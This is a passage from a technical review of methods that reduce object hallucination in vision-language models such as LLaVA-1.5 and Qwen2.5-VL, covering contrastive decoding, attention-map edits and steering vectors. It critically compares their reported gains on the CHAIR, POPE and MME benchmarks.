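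CRoPS does report a score of 50.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B for beam search, a deterministic method that keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. With nearly the same prompt and model, Bendre and colleagues measured 57.4% for sampling and 50.0% for greedy decoding. If that difference carries over, around 7 of the 17.5 points that CRoPS gained on LLaVA would come from removing randomness, and about 10 would come from the method itself. For Qwen, removing randomness may account for the whole gain, since greedy decoding alone took Qwen2.5-VL from 31.2% to 22.8% in Bendre and colleagues' test, a larger drop than CRoPS achieved on the older Qwen2-VL.

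One control in the paper suggests that the remaining points on LLaVA are real. With the second impaired run alone, CHAIR-S was 43.2%. When Anand and colleagues removed the same number of text tokens at random, it was 50.7%, about the level of greedy decoding. The result therefore depends on what the impaired run lacks, a dependence that the experiments on VCD did not find. This is the best evidence so far that a contrastive method can do more than change the decoding, though it comes from Anand and colleagues' test of their own method on a single benchmark. They also seem to have compared settings on that benchmark, but the worst of the five settings they list still had a CHAIR-S of 43.5%.

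The evidence for gains is weaker on POPE. CRoPS raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on the COCO subsets from 81.7% to 83.9%, but both critical studies got about 85.5% from the same model on those subsets using greedy decoding with no intervention.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, accept part of the criticism. They observed that subtracting at every step can spoil correct captions and add hallucinations to captions that had none. HALMES therefore switches on a contrastive method such as VCD only once a detector finds that a hallucination is likely.

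At each token, the detector records how much attention each layer and head gives to the picture, how much goes to the prompt and to the text so far, and how widely the attention spreads. To get training data, Hu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 COCO pictures and used CHAIR to find invented objects. They then labelled the stretch of text before each object noun according to whether the object was real. Attention spread more widely as the model approached the noun for an invented object. In the middle and deep layers, attention to the picture was higher before an invented object than before a real one.

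Like MHSA, HALMES trains an add-on with labelled examples while the vision-language model stays frozen. Since the labels come from CHAIR, a good CHAIR score afterwards partly reflects training on the same metric used for evaluation.

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement over contrastive methods that intervene at every step. If intervening does harm, a detector that hardly ever fired would also improve on those methods. Beating VCD therefore doesn't establish an improvement over greedy decoding without subtraction, which is the comparison that matters. Even if the detector fires at the right step, the subtraction still has to lower the score of the right word, and in Bendre and colleagues' tests VCD raised and lowered the scores of invented objects about equally often.

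## Editing attention maps in selected layers

Attention edits change how much information each layer takes from the image. Contrastive decoding acts later, changing the model's scores after the last layer, when the image has already influenced the current token.

The usual argument for editing attention maps is that models give too little attention to the image. In *ClearSight*, Yin and colleagues measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 POPE examples. In the middle layers, the visual tokens received much less attention than the system prompt (the fixed text that opens every conversation) or the user's question. If this causes hallucination, increasing attention to the image should make hallucination less frequent.

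Several attention edits greatly reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions, even compared with greedy decoding, but the effect is much smaller in newer models. On yes/no questions the gains are small or contested, and the evidence mostly lacks the kind of sham comparisons that overturned the case for VCD.

### Moving a fixed budget

A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the picture can gain weight only if something else loses it. Suppose the visual tokens together hold a share $s$ of the attention, and an edit multiplies each of their weights by $g$. The weights now add up to $1-s+gs$. Dividing by that total restores the sum to 1 and gives the picture a new share of

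$$s' = \frac{gs}{1-s+gs}$$

If the picture receives 10% of the attention, doubling its weights and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 raises its share to 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Adding $\ln g$ to the picture's scores before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying its weights by $g$ and then rescaling.

PAI (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) is the simplest use of this idea. It raises attention to every visual token, starting at the layer where the prompt's first token begins to receive a disproportionate share of attention. The full version also subtracts the output scores from a run without the image, so some later comparisons test PAI both with and without this contrastive step.

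*ClearSight* proposes VAF, which multiplies the attention scores before the softmax instead of the weights after it. When a word of the question attends to a token with score $z$, VAF changes the score to $(1+\alpha)z$ if the token is visual and to $(1-\beta)z$ if it belongs to the system prompt. The standard settings are $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

Before renormalisation, VAF multiplies a visual token's weight by $e^{\alpha z}$, so the change depends on the score $z$ itself. At $z = 4$ the weight grows by 82%, but at $z = -4$ it shrinks by 45%. The sign of the score therefore decides whether a patch gains or loses attention, even though the sign means nothing by itself in the unmodified model, where adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its weights unchanged. Yin and colleagues don't report how often visual tokens have negative scores, so it is unclear how reliably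 VAF increases attention to the image.

### Why a few layers may be enough

Each layer adds its attention output to the hidden state, and later layers work with the sum, so information that enters at layer 10 is still available at layer 30. An edit therefore only has to cover the layers where the text tokens pick up the picture's content. In Song and colleagues' masking experiments, those layers came before about layer 20 in most models.

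Yin and colleagues searched for these layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the answer depends on that weight. The flow of information from the image to the question mattered most in layers 8–15. They then boosted image attention in layers 0–5, 10–15 or 20–25. Accuracy on POPE's random COCO questions changed much only when they boosted layers 10–15.

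For captions, the right layers to edit may be later ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) tracked attention while models wrote descriptions and found that words for objects drew on the image most distinctively in layers 20 to 27, while other words hardly drew on it at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for layers 8 to 15, which came from gradients. A gradient estimates a weight's effect on a short answer, whereas a large attention weight may have little effect on the output. Still, layers chosen on yes/no questions may not suit captions.

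### Choosing patches and heads

Multiplying all visual weights by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged, so if the model attends mostly to the wrong part of a picture, PAI makes it attend to that part even more. *Attention to Details, Logits to Truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026) raises this objection and proposes boosting only the tokens relevant to the task.

Some misplaced attention goes to attention sinks, tokens that absorb a lot of attention but carry little content. The prompt's first token is usually a sink, and some image patches are sinks too. VAR (Kang et al., 2025) moves surplus attention from both kinds of sink to the remaining visual tokens. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) averages the attention maps over the first few generated tokens, then subtracts them layer by layer. This should largely cancel out patches that draw heavy attention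 in every layer, while keeping those that stand out at a particular layer.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of noise in *Latent Attention Denoising* (LAD). They argue that using the softmax implicitly assumes independent noise in the attention scores, although real errors have structure, such as sinks. They define an energy function, which assigns a number to each pattern of attention, and use it to derive a formula for the direction in which to correct the scores. LAD takes one step in that direction before the softmax. Luo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both captions and questions, at about the speed of greedy decoding.

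VisFlow, introduced in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), selects both patches and heads. For each visual token, it adds up the attention received from the other visual tokens. A token counts as salient if its total exceeds one-twentieth of the highest total, and as a sink if it exceeds half. VisFlow then multiplies the text's attention to salient patches by 10 for captions and by 20 for POPE. These edits are drastic, since multiplying by 20 would raise patches that held 10% of the attention to 69%. VisFlow also weakens two kinds of heads. If a head gives more than 80% of its attention to the system prompt, VisFlow cuts that attention by 60% before renormalisation. If a head in layers 0 to 7 attends heavily to other text, VisFlow removes all its attention to text.

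The treatment of sinks is inconsistent between methods, and even within VisFlow. For captions, VisFlow multiplies attention to sink patches by 0.4. On POPE, it multiplies that attention by 20, because Tang and colleagues think sinks collect information about the whole picture. VAR takes attention away from the same kind of token. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) goes further and sets about 1.5% of image tokens to zero (nine of LLaVA's 576), choosing ones that receive high attention. It reports that these tokens cause most object hallucinations. All three papers report improvements. Sinks may help with some tasks and hurt with others, but some of the improvement may also have little to do with sinks.

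Restricting an edit to certain heads can limit its side effects. VAF changes only the half of the heads in each layer that already attend most to the image. When Yin and colleagues extended the edit to all heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy barely changed (89.9% against 89.8%), but CIDEr on the NoCaps captions fell from 78.8 to 76.4. The unmodified model scored 78.7, so the restricted edit did not reduce caption quality.

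### Guidance from captions and from the model's own predictions

*CAI* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared requests for a description with ordinary questions about the same 1,000 images. The description requests increased LLaVA's attention to the image in 66% of the heads and in 30 of the 32 layers. CAI tries to produce the same increase in attention when the user asks something else.

To calibrate CAI, Li and colleagues first tried 13 description requests on 100 questions and kept the one that changed the attention weights least. They then ran the model on 1,000 questions from LLaVA's training data, once with the original question and once with the chosen request. For each head, they trained a small classifier to tell the two cases apart, then selected the 100 heads with the most accurate classifiers, mostly in layers 7 to 20. For each selected head, they averaged the difference between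 its two outputs to get a fixed vector $S$. CAI adds $1.5\,S$ to that head's output for every new question.

CAI shifts the outputs of individual attention heads, much as steering vectors would, and leaves the attention maps unchanged.

VGA takes its guidance from the model's predictions at the image patches. The step that turns the last token's hidden state into word scores can be applied to a patch's hidden state as well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Model Where to Look*, found that the resulting words often match what the patch shows. To answer the question about the chair, VGA reads off the probability $c_i$ of "chair" at every patch $i$ and turns these numbers into a map:

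$$G_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad \hat a_i = a_i + \beta G_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the original attention weight, and $\beta$ is 0.25 for POPE and 0.2 for captions. VGA doesn't renormalise, so the text keeps its original weight and the total rises to $1+\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, a picture that held 10% of the attention now holds 0.35 out of 1.25, or 28%. A further factor weakens the guidance for heads whose output already resembles what the map would add.

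The map also helps when there is no chair. For absent objects, only 42% of the map's weight fell on the more informative half or so of the picture, compared with 64% for present objects. VGA therefore directs attention to bare wall and similar background, and the model answers that the object is missing. This is closer to giving the model a detector's result than to having it examine the picture, and the detector isn't especially good. When Zhao and colleagues answered POPE questions from the patch probabilities alone, accuracy was well above chance but lower than the model's own.

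A request for a caption doesn't name an object, so VGA starts with the patches whose predicted words are most certain. As the model writes, VGA lowers the weight of patches that match words already in the caption, which shifts the description toward the rest of the image.

### Contrast inside the attention layers

In *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) move the subtraction of contrastive decoding into the attention layers. At each step, their method, ACG, computes a layer's attention output twice for the newest token, once normally and once with the visual tokens masked, and adds the difference, multiplied by $\gamma$, to the normal output. Both versions use the same queries, keys and values, so ACG doesn't need a second run of the model.

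A little algebra shows how close this is to simple amplification. Let $\bar v_{\text{img}}$ be the weighted average of the values at the visual tokens and $\bar v_{\text{txt}}$ the average at all other tokens. The normal output is $s\,\bar v_{\text{img}} + (1-s)\,\bar v_{\text{txt}}$, and the masked output is just $\bar v_{\text{txt}}$. The difference is $s(\bar v_{\text{img}} - \bar v_{\text{txt}})$, so the corrected output is

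$$(1+\gamma)s\,\bar v_{\text{img}} + \big(1-(1+\gamma)s\big)\,\bar v_{\text{txt}}$$

The picture's share of attention grows from $s$ to $(1+\gamma)s$. At $\gamma = 2.4$, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, a share of 10% becomes 34%. If the picture starts with more than 29%, the text's weight becomes negative, which cannot happen with ordinary renormalisation.

ACG avoids this with a further step. Jo and colleagues point out that the masked output still contains visual information, because earlier layers have already mixed it into the text tokens. They therefore remove the component of the correction along $\bar v_{\text{txt}}$, which leaves $\gamma s$ times the component of $\bar v_{\text{img}}$ orthogonal to $\bar v_{\text{txt}}$. The final correction adds more of what the image supplies and the text does not, without subtracting the text's contribution.

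*Beyond Logits* (2026) also moves part of the contrast into attention. It argues that the older methods can promote improbable words because they subtract output scores. The plausibility constraint is meant to limit this problem.

The methods differ in how much of the model they touch and in what they need beforehand:

| Method | Where it acts in LLaVA-1.5-7B | What its designers chose or measured first |
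|---|---|---|
| PAI | From layer 2 onwards, in Zhao and colleagues' tests | Starting layer and strength |
| VAF | Layers 9–14, half of the heads | Layers, from 500 POPE examples; two strengths |
| VisFlow | Patches from layer 2; text heads in layers 0–7; system-prompt heads throughout | Thresholds and multipliers, different for POPE and captions |
| CAI | 100 heads, mostly in layers 7–20 | Heads and vectors, from about 1,100 questions |
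| VGA | Layers 2–16 | Strengths, with a separate validation set for captions |
| ACG | Attention output of the newest token | One strength per model |

### Yes/no questions

Gains on POPE again depend heavily on the baseline. Three groups compared PAI with their own methods. Jo and colleagues used greedy decoding, and PAI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 79.1% to 79.3%. Zhao and colleagues also used greedy decoding but ran PAI without its contrastive step. Accuracy on the adversarial questions, averaged over three image collections, fell from 71.9% to 70.8%. Li and colleagues used sampling as the baseline, and PAI appears to gain 4.2 points in their table.

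CAI's own result has the same problem. CAI scores 84.3% on the adversarial COCO questions in its main table and 84.5% in three others, compared with 79.0% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. According to the appendix, the 79.0% comes from direct sampling, but the section that varies CAI's settings uses it as the baseline for runs described as greedy. With greedy decoding and no intervention, the same model scored 82.3% in *ClearSight* and 83.6% in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. CAI's advantage over those baselines is about one or two points, though CAI might also do better with greedy decoding.

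VisFlow's large gains on POPE are measured against a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues report that F1 on the adversarial questions rose from 73.5 with greedy decoding to 84.4 with VisFlow. The developers of LLaVA-1.5 reported 84.2 for their 7B model with no intervention. Tang and colleagues prompted the model to "find evidence first" before answering, which may have lowered the baseline. On this comparison, most of VisFlow's improvement only restores the score an ordinary prompt would have given.

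Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of answer changed. The next table gives the number of absent objects, out of 1,500, that the model said were present, calculated from the reported scores. All runs use greedy decoding except those for CAI.

| Method and test | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B, random COCO | 88.2% → 89.8% | 81.5% → 86.2% | about 75 → 100 |
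| VAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial GQA | 76.3% → 79.7% | 89.3% → 88.0% | about 550 → 430 |
| ACG, LLaVA-1.5, adversarial COCO | 79.1% → 83.2% | 88.9% → 79.9% | about 460 → 200 |
| ACG, Qwen-VL, adversarial COCO | 84.1% → 83.5% | 74.4% → 83.9% | about 95 → 250 |
| CAI, LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial COCO | 79.0% → 84.3% | about 73% → 85% | about 220 → 250 |

The edited model hallucinated more objects than the unmodified model in three of the five tests, including the test of CAI. CAI's gain came from the model recognising more of the objects that were present.

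Unlike VCD, which pushed answers towards "Yes" wherever the two critical studies tested it, these edits moved the share of "Yes" answers closer to half, whether it started above or below. ACG lowered the share from 60% to 47% in LLaVA and raised it from 40% to 50% in Qwen-VL. The starting share matters because Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) showed in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* that the imbalance varies between question sets.

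Adding a constant to the margin between "Yes" and "No", chosen separately for each model, could produce the same movement. Bendre and colleagues used this as a sham control, and it beat VCD. *ClearSight*, *CAI* and *Tell Model Where to Look* do not include this control. It is especially important for ACG, whose strength also differs by model. ACG's average gain on LLaVA across the three COCO subsets was 1.2 points, from 84.8% to 86.0%. In Bendre and colleagues' test on those subsets, a constant alone gained 1.4 points over greedy decoding, though they used the correct answers to choose it.

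There is stronger evidence that VAF has a real effect, because the same settings on the same model moved answers towards "Yes" on COCO and towards "No" on GQA, and a constant shift towards one answer could not do both. But the result did not replicate when Zhao and colleagues re-ran VAF with the same strengths and layers. It lowered accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B in all three subsets, from 71.9% to 69.6% on the adversarial one. Their scores imply that the unmodified model answered "Yes" about 73% of the time on that subset and that VAF raised this to about 76%.

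One of *ClearSight*'s own rows is also suspect, so VAF's reported gain on adversarial COCO questions, from 82.3% to 83.4%, deserves little weight. POPE's subsets differ only in the absent objects they ask about, so a model using greedy decoding should recognise present objects equally often in each. With VAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises them 86.2% of the time on the random and popular COCO questions but 78.9% on the adversarial ones. The rate is constant across subsets on the other two image collections, as expected.

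VGA did better than VAF and PAI in that re-run, which is unsurprising because the group that designed VGA ran it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VGA raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 71.9% to 77.0%. But *ClearSight* reports an average of 77.6% for the unmodified model on the adversarial questions from the same three collections, so a difference in set-up affected accuracy more than VGA did. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, VGA raised accuracy on these questions by 0.04 points.

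In one relevant control, the location of VGA's added attention affected accuracy. On questions about objects present in the picture, accuracy rose as the map became more precise, and was lowest when the same attention was spread evenly. Even when the map barely overlapped with the object, accuracy was 88.5%, against 87.1% with an even spread. So the map carries some useful information about the object, although this doesn't show that it beats a constant.

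### Captions

The evidence for attention edits is much stronger in a test by Zhao and colleagues. They prompted models for long captions (up to 512 tokens) of 500 COCO images, used greedy decoding throughout, and ran PAI without its contrastive step. The table gives CHAIR-S in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.2 | 52.6 | 34.2 | 39.2 |
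| VAF | 52.4 | 49.6 | 32.8 | 38.2 |
| PAI | 33.6 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| VGA | 29.8 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |

PAI's reduction of nearly 19 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B is far too large to be chance, and the explanation that undermined VCD doesn't apply because the test used greedy decoding. The group that reported it was promoting a rival method, so it had no reason to overstate PAI's benefit. Jo and colleagues, who were also promoting a rival, ACG, found a larger effect. With captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 56.2% to 25.6% with PAI and to 21% with ACG. F1, which here combines the accuracy and completeness of the objects mentioned, rose from 70.6 to 75.9 with PAI and 74.4 with ACG, so the captions didn't improve just by leaving objects out.

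VAF fails on captions, possibly because its formula changes how the question's tokens attend to the image and doesn't include the answer's tokens. A one-word answer depends mostly on the question's tokens, but the model generates a caption over many steps after them.

Most of the benefit disappears in the newer models. PAI has almost no effect on LLaVA-NeXT. On Qwen2.5-VL it lowers CHAIR-S by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance with 500 images, but F1 drops from 75.0 to 71.9. On AMBER's captioning test, PAI raises the share of Qwen2.5-VL's responses with a hallucination from 25.9% to 34.7%. VGA lowers it slightly, to 24.2%, but the share of the picture's objects that the captions cover also falls, from 64.8% to 61.8%. Perhaps the newer models already attend more to the image, which leaves less to correct. Whatever the reason, results on LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to how these edits would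 affect a current model.

CAI and VisFlow have smaller effects on captions. In captions of up to 64 tokens, CAI lowered CHAIR-S from 20.8% to 17.2%, this time against greedy decoding. VisFlow lowered it from 20% to 15% at the same length, while recall rose from 59.1% to 63.1%. (One of the paper's tables swaps the CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I headings.) Tang and colleagues report every CHAIR-S figure as a whole number, which suggests that they used about 100 pictures. The standard error would then be about four points, so a five-point drop is weak evidence of an improvement.

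An experiment in *Tell Model Where to Look* casts doubt on the explanation for VGA's success with captions. Zhao and colleagues replaced the initial map $G$ with $1-G$, so that the least informative patches got the most attention. CHAIR-S rose only from 29.8% to 30.6%, still far below the unmodified model's 52.2%. The difference is well within the noise, and about 96% of the gain remained after the reversal, although they present the result as evidence that VGA's map improves captions.

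The test is also less severe than it sounds. If the entries of $G$ add up to 1 over several hundred patches, each is tiny, so the "reversed" map $1-G$ is almost uniform. VGA also continued to lower the weight of patches already described, so the map soon carried some information. Still, the result suggests that for captions the extra attention matters much more than where it initially goes. That would also explain why PAI, which doesn't select patches, comes so close to VGA on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

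Increasing attention to the picture may not be the only way to reduce hallucination. Tang and colleagues silenced small groups of heads in LLaVA-1.5. Silencing the heads most attentive to the picture raised CHAIR-S from 20% to 46%, which confirms that those heads matter. Silencing random heads left it at 20%. But silencing text-focused heads in the shallow layers lowered it to 15%, the same as the full VisFlow method, though with a lower recall of 57.4%. The test used so few pictures that the comparison is only suggestive. The random heads are still a useful control, because they show that the improvement doesn't come from just any disruption of attention.

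### Strength, timing and position

Most attention edits work only in a narrow range of strengths. On Zhao and colleagues' validation images for captions, with the other setting fixed, VGA gave these results on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Strength β | CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6 | 76.5 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 76.8 |
| 0.20 | 32.8 | 77.7 |
| 0.25 | 11.8 | 69.1 |

Raising the setting from 0.20 to 0.25 cuts the number of captions with hallucinations by almost two-thirds, but it also lowers F1 by 8.6 points, presumably because the captions mention far fewer real objects. Reporting only CHAIR-S would hide this loss and make 0.25 look like the best setting. Zhao and colleagues did choose their setting on images outside the test set.

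CAI is similarly sensitive to the number of heads. On the adversarial COCO questions, accuracy was 80.8% with 75 heads, 84.5% with 100 and 83.0% with 200. The gain of almost four points from adding 25 heads is hard to explain if the heads differ only gradually in their sensitivity to captions. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on the same benchmark as their main result, so part of the advantage at 100 heads may be luck. CAI also raised the total MME score by about 198 points but lowered the score for translating text from 72.5 to 50.0.

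For VAF, Yin and colleagues found that amplifying attention to the image improved accuracy on the random COCO questions at strengths up to 0.25 and reduced it at higher strengths. Suppressing attention to the system prompt by more than 0.15 also hurt performance. They suggest that the model still needs the suppressed text, and that giving the image too much weight disrupts the balance between image and text.

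A fixed strength can also fail in captions because some words depend on the picture more than others, so a multiplier too weak to correct one word can spoil the next. In an example from *AdaIAT* (2026), PAI removes invented cars from a description but makes the text monotonous by repeating the same subjects. CHAIR wouldn't count this repetition as an error, since naming a real object twice isn't a hallucination.

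AdaIAT increases attention to the text the model has already written, by an amount that varies with the layer and the head, and reports accurate captions without repetition. If that result holds up, neglect of the image can't fully explain hallucination, because this edit reduces attention to everything else, including the image. VisFlow claims an improvement from nearly the opposite change, which weakens attention to text in the early layers.

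Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to what matters in a picture, because they depend partly on position. LLaVA's language model encodes the distance between tokens with rotary position embedding, and Tang and colleagues found that visual tokens close to the text in the sequence received disproportionately high attention. In LLaVA, these tokens represent the bottom of the picture, because the encoder lists patches row by row from the top. PAI amplifies this bias along with the rest of the attention to the image. Methods that rank patches by the attention they receive may also rank some too highly because of their place in the sequence. VGA partly avoids the problem by using predicted words to rank patches, but its edit still adds to attention weights that contain the bias.

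## Steering hidden states and making one-time edits

Steering adds a precomputed vector to a model's hidden states. Other methods make a single change to the processed prompt or the model's weights before the model begins its answer.

On LLaVA-1.5, several of these methods greatly reduce the share of captions with invented objects, and most add almost no running time. On newer models, the reductions are usually a few percentage points, and the tests are too small to distinguish them from chance.

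### Making a steering vector

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096. A designer feeds the model captions that fit their pictures and finds an average hidden state of (3, 1). With captions that contain invented objects, the average is (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference:

$$v = (3, 1) - (1, 2) = (2, -1)$$

When the model later answers a user, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state, $h' = h + \lambda v$. If $h$ is (1, 2) and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new state is (2, 1.5), halfway between the two averages. At $\lambda = 3$ it is (7, −1), which is far from both averages and perhaps from any state the later layers received in training.

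Designers can use other contrasts, such as a clean picture against a noisy one, or a picture against no picture. Whatever the contrast, a fixed vector adds the same numbers whether or not the user's picture shows a chair at the table, so it provides no information about that picture. It can only change how the later layers use the evidence they already have.

A vector added after an early layer can have different effects on different pictures, because many further layers process the sum. Adding a vector after the last layer is close to adding a fixed amount to each word's score. On a yes/no question, that is nearly the constant shift that beat VCD in Bendre and colleagues' test, so a constant shift is the obvious control for any late-layer steering method.

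### Fixed vectors at every step

VTI, which Liu, Ye and colleagues published in 2024, steers both the image encoder and the language model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, give the language-model part as

$$\tilde h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

where $v^{(\ell)}$ is the average difference between the states for true and hallucinated captions.

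Two groups promoting rival methods found that VTI reduces object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions. CHAIR-S fell from 54% to 35% in Wu and colleagues' test, and from 47.4% to 35.4% with greedy decoding in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Neither group had a reason to overstate VTI's benefit, so this is one of the better-supported results for steering.

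The side effects can be severe. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 14% to 9% in captions of up to 64 tokens but raised it from 31% to 35% in captions of up to 512 tokens. The score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that test recognition, reading, knowledge and spatial reasoning, fell from 70.2 to 56.4. On LLaVA-1.5, it fell by only three points. Wu and colleagues may not have found the best strength for VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

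Results on MME also depend on which part a paper reports. *Prefill-Time Intervention* reports that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's score on the four hallucination tests from 611.6 to 633.3. Wu and colleagues found that VTI lowered the score for the whole benchmark from 1,754 to 1,507. If both results hold, VTI helps with questions about objects and their properties but damages other abilities.

### A different vector for each question

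In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that one fixed vector can't suit every question. Their method, DMAS, steers the outputs of selected attention heads, as CAI does, and uses two kinds of vector.

DMAS builds its truthfulness vectors from questions in two benchmarks, SEED and AMBER, each paired with its right answer and a wrong one. It sorts the questions into four groups by meaning and averages the difference in head outputs between right and wrong answers within each group. When a user asks a question, a small text model finds the group with the most similar questions, and DMAS uses that group's vector.

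The visual vector comes from a clean picture with a sentence naming the objects in it, and a noisy copy with a sentence naming absent objects. An object detector supplies the names. Because the sentence changes along with the picture, the vector reflects the false text as well as the image noise.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DMAS lowered CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 30.8%. The truthfulness vector alone brought it to 34.2% and the visual vector alone to 42.4%. The paper doesn't report how many real objects the captions still mentioned.

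The gains on yes/no questions mostly come from weak baselines. In the headline result from Yin, Chen and colleagues, DMAS raises the score on MME's hallucination tests by 94.66 points, from 565.33 to 659.99. But they ran DMAS with greedy decoding, and their appendix lists 604.99 for the unmodified model with the same decoding, so the fair gain is 55 points. On POPE's GQA questions, they report an average gain of 6.9 percentage points, to 85.3%. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, the same model averaged 84.8% on those questions with greedy decoding and no intervention.

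AMBER shows the same pattern. DMAS raised accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 67.4% to 81.9%, but *Prefill-Time Intervention* reports 81.5% for the unmodified model under greedy decoding. The DMAS vectors were built partly from AMBER questions, but this overlap probably matters little, because vectors built from another dataset, PHD, gave nearly the same F1 on AMBER (86.9 against 87.2).

### Removing the language prior

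Wu and colleagues' method, REVIS, has the model read the same true caption with and without the picture, and takes the difference between the hidden states. They argue that this raw vector also contains a tendency to guess, which they call the language prior. To estimate the prior, they run the model without the picture and subtract the hidden state for a refusal, such as "I don't see any image here", from the state for a hallucinated caption.

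REVIS then removes the part of the raw vector $v$ that points along the prior $u$:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

If $v$ is (3, 1) and $u$ is (1, 1), then $v \cdot u = 4$ and $\|u\|^2 = 2$, so REVIS subtracts (2, 2) from $v$, leaving (1, −1). Steering along this new vector no longer moves the state along $u$.

$u$ probably does not isolate guessing, because a caption and a refusal also differ in length, wording and subject. It may largely reflect the difference between describing a scene and declining to describe one.

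REVIS steers a single layer, and only when the current state looks risky. It measures risk as the negative cosine similarity between the state and $v_\perp$, so risk is high when the two point in different directions. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and the risk threshold using yes/no questions about 100 COCO images. For Qwen2.5-VL, they set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the risks for correct answers, so about a fifth of the correct answers in the calibration set would also have triggered steering.

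The raw vector made Qwen2.5-VL break down at a strength of about 0.7, while the purified one worked at 1.6. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that removing the prior is necessary, but part of the difference may come from the vectors' lengths. In the example above, the purified vector is less than half as long as the raw one, so the same strength moves the state less than half as far. Wu and colleagues report that the raw vector and the prior were very similar in deep layers, which would shorten the purified vector considerably, but they don't give the lengths. The purified vector can also make a model break down. At a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered a request for a description with only "image.jpg)".

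On POPE, the effect of REVIS on Qwen2.5-VL is much like a shift towards answering "Yes". On the adversarial questions, REVIS raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 79.9% to 86.4%. The reported scores imply that the model also wrongly said "Yes" to about 162 of the 1,500 absent objects, up from about 85. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

InternVL3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On average, it recognized 89.5% of present objects, down from 92.5%, and the number of absent objects it said were present fell from about 243 to 179 per subset. In both models, the share of "Yes" answers moved closer to half. Since REVIS acts in the last few layers, a constant chosen for each model might have the same effect, but Wu and colleagues don't test one.

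In LLaVA-1.5's captions, steering cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) from 54% to 30%, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIR-I) only fell from 15.8% to 14.2%. So the steered captions probably mention fewer objects, or the hallucinated objects are concentrated in fewer captions. The paper doesn't report recall or caption length. In one of its examples, the steered caption mentions three times that people at a ribbon-cutting ceremony are wearing ties.

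### Changing the prompt once

A method can also steer the model's representation of the prompt without intervening during generation. *Prefill-Time Intervention* proposes PTI, which adds vectors to every layer's cached keys and values after the model has processed the image and the question.

PTI computes its vectors from 100 COCO examples. For the visual vectors, it uses COCO's object outlines to make one picture with only the object and another with only the background, then averages the difference in keys and values over all the visual tokens. For the text vectors, it compares a caption's object words with its remaining words. PTI adds the visual vectors to every visual token and the text vectors only to the last token of the prompt.

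This produced the largest reduction of any method in this section. With greedy decoding, CHAIR-S fell from 47.4% to 15.4% on LLaVA-1.5, from 39.6% to 20.6% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 25.8% to 19.2% on DeepSeek-VL-Chat. CHAIR-I on LLaVA-1.5 also fell, from 13.7% to 5.4%, so the improvement doesn't come only from mentioning fewer objects. But the captions lost content, and F1 fell from 75.3 to 72.7. With the visual vectors alone, CHAIR-S was 16.8% and F1 was 70.3.

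In one example of such a loss, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 describes a cat on a desk with a keyboard, books, a television and a refrigerator, while the PTI version mentions only the cat and the desk.

The paper's explanation is that steering during decoding comes too late, because one early mistake leads to others. It reports that VISTA, another steering method, reduced hallucinations but raised the proportion that followed from earlier ones. However, that proportion can rise even as the number of such hallucinations falls, if isolated ones fall faster.

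PTI's results on yes/no questions are less impressive. With sampling, it raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.9% to 82.2%. In the studies critical of contrastive decoding, greedy decoding reached about 85.5% with no intervention.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt without a steering vector. The first token, usually an attention sink, can normally attend only to itself, so it can't contain any information about the picture or the question. BOS Summary lifts this restriction in one layer during prefill, giving the first token a weighted sum of the whole prompt that later tokens can attend to.

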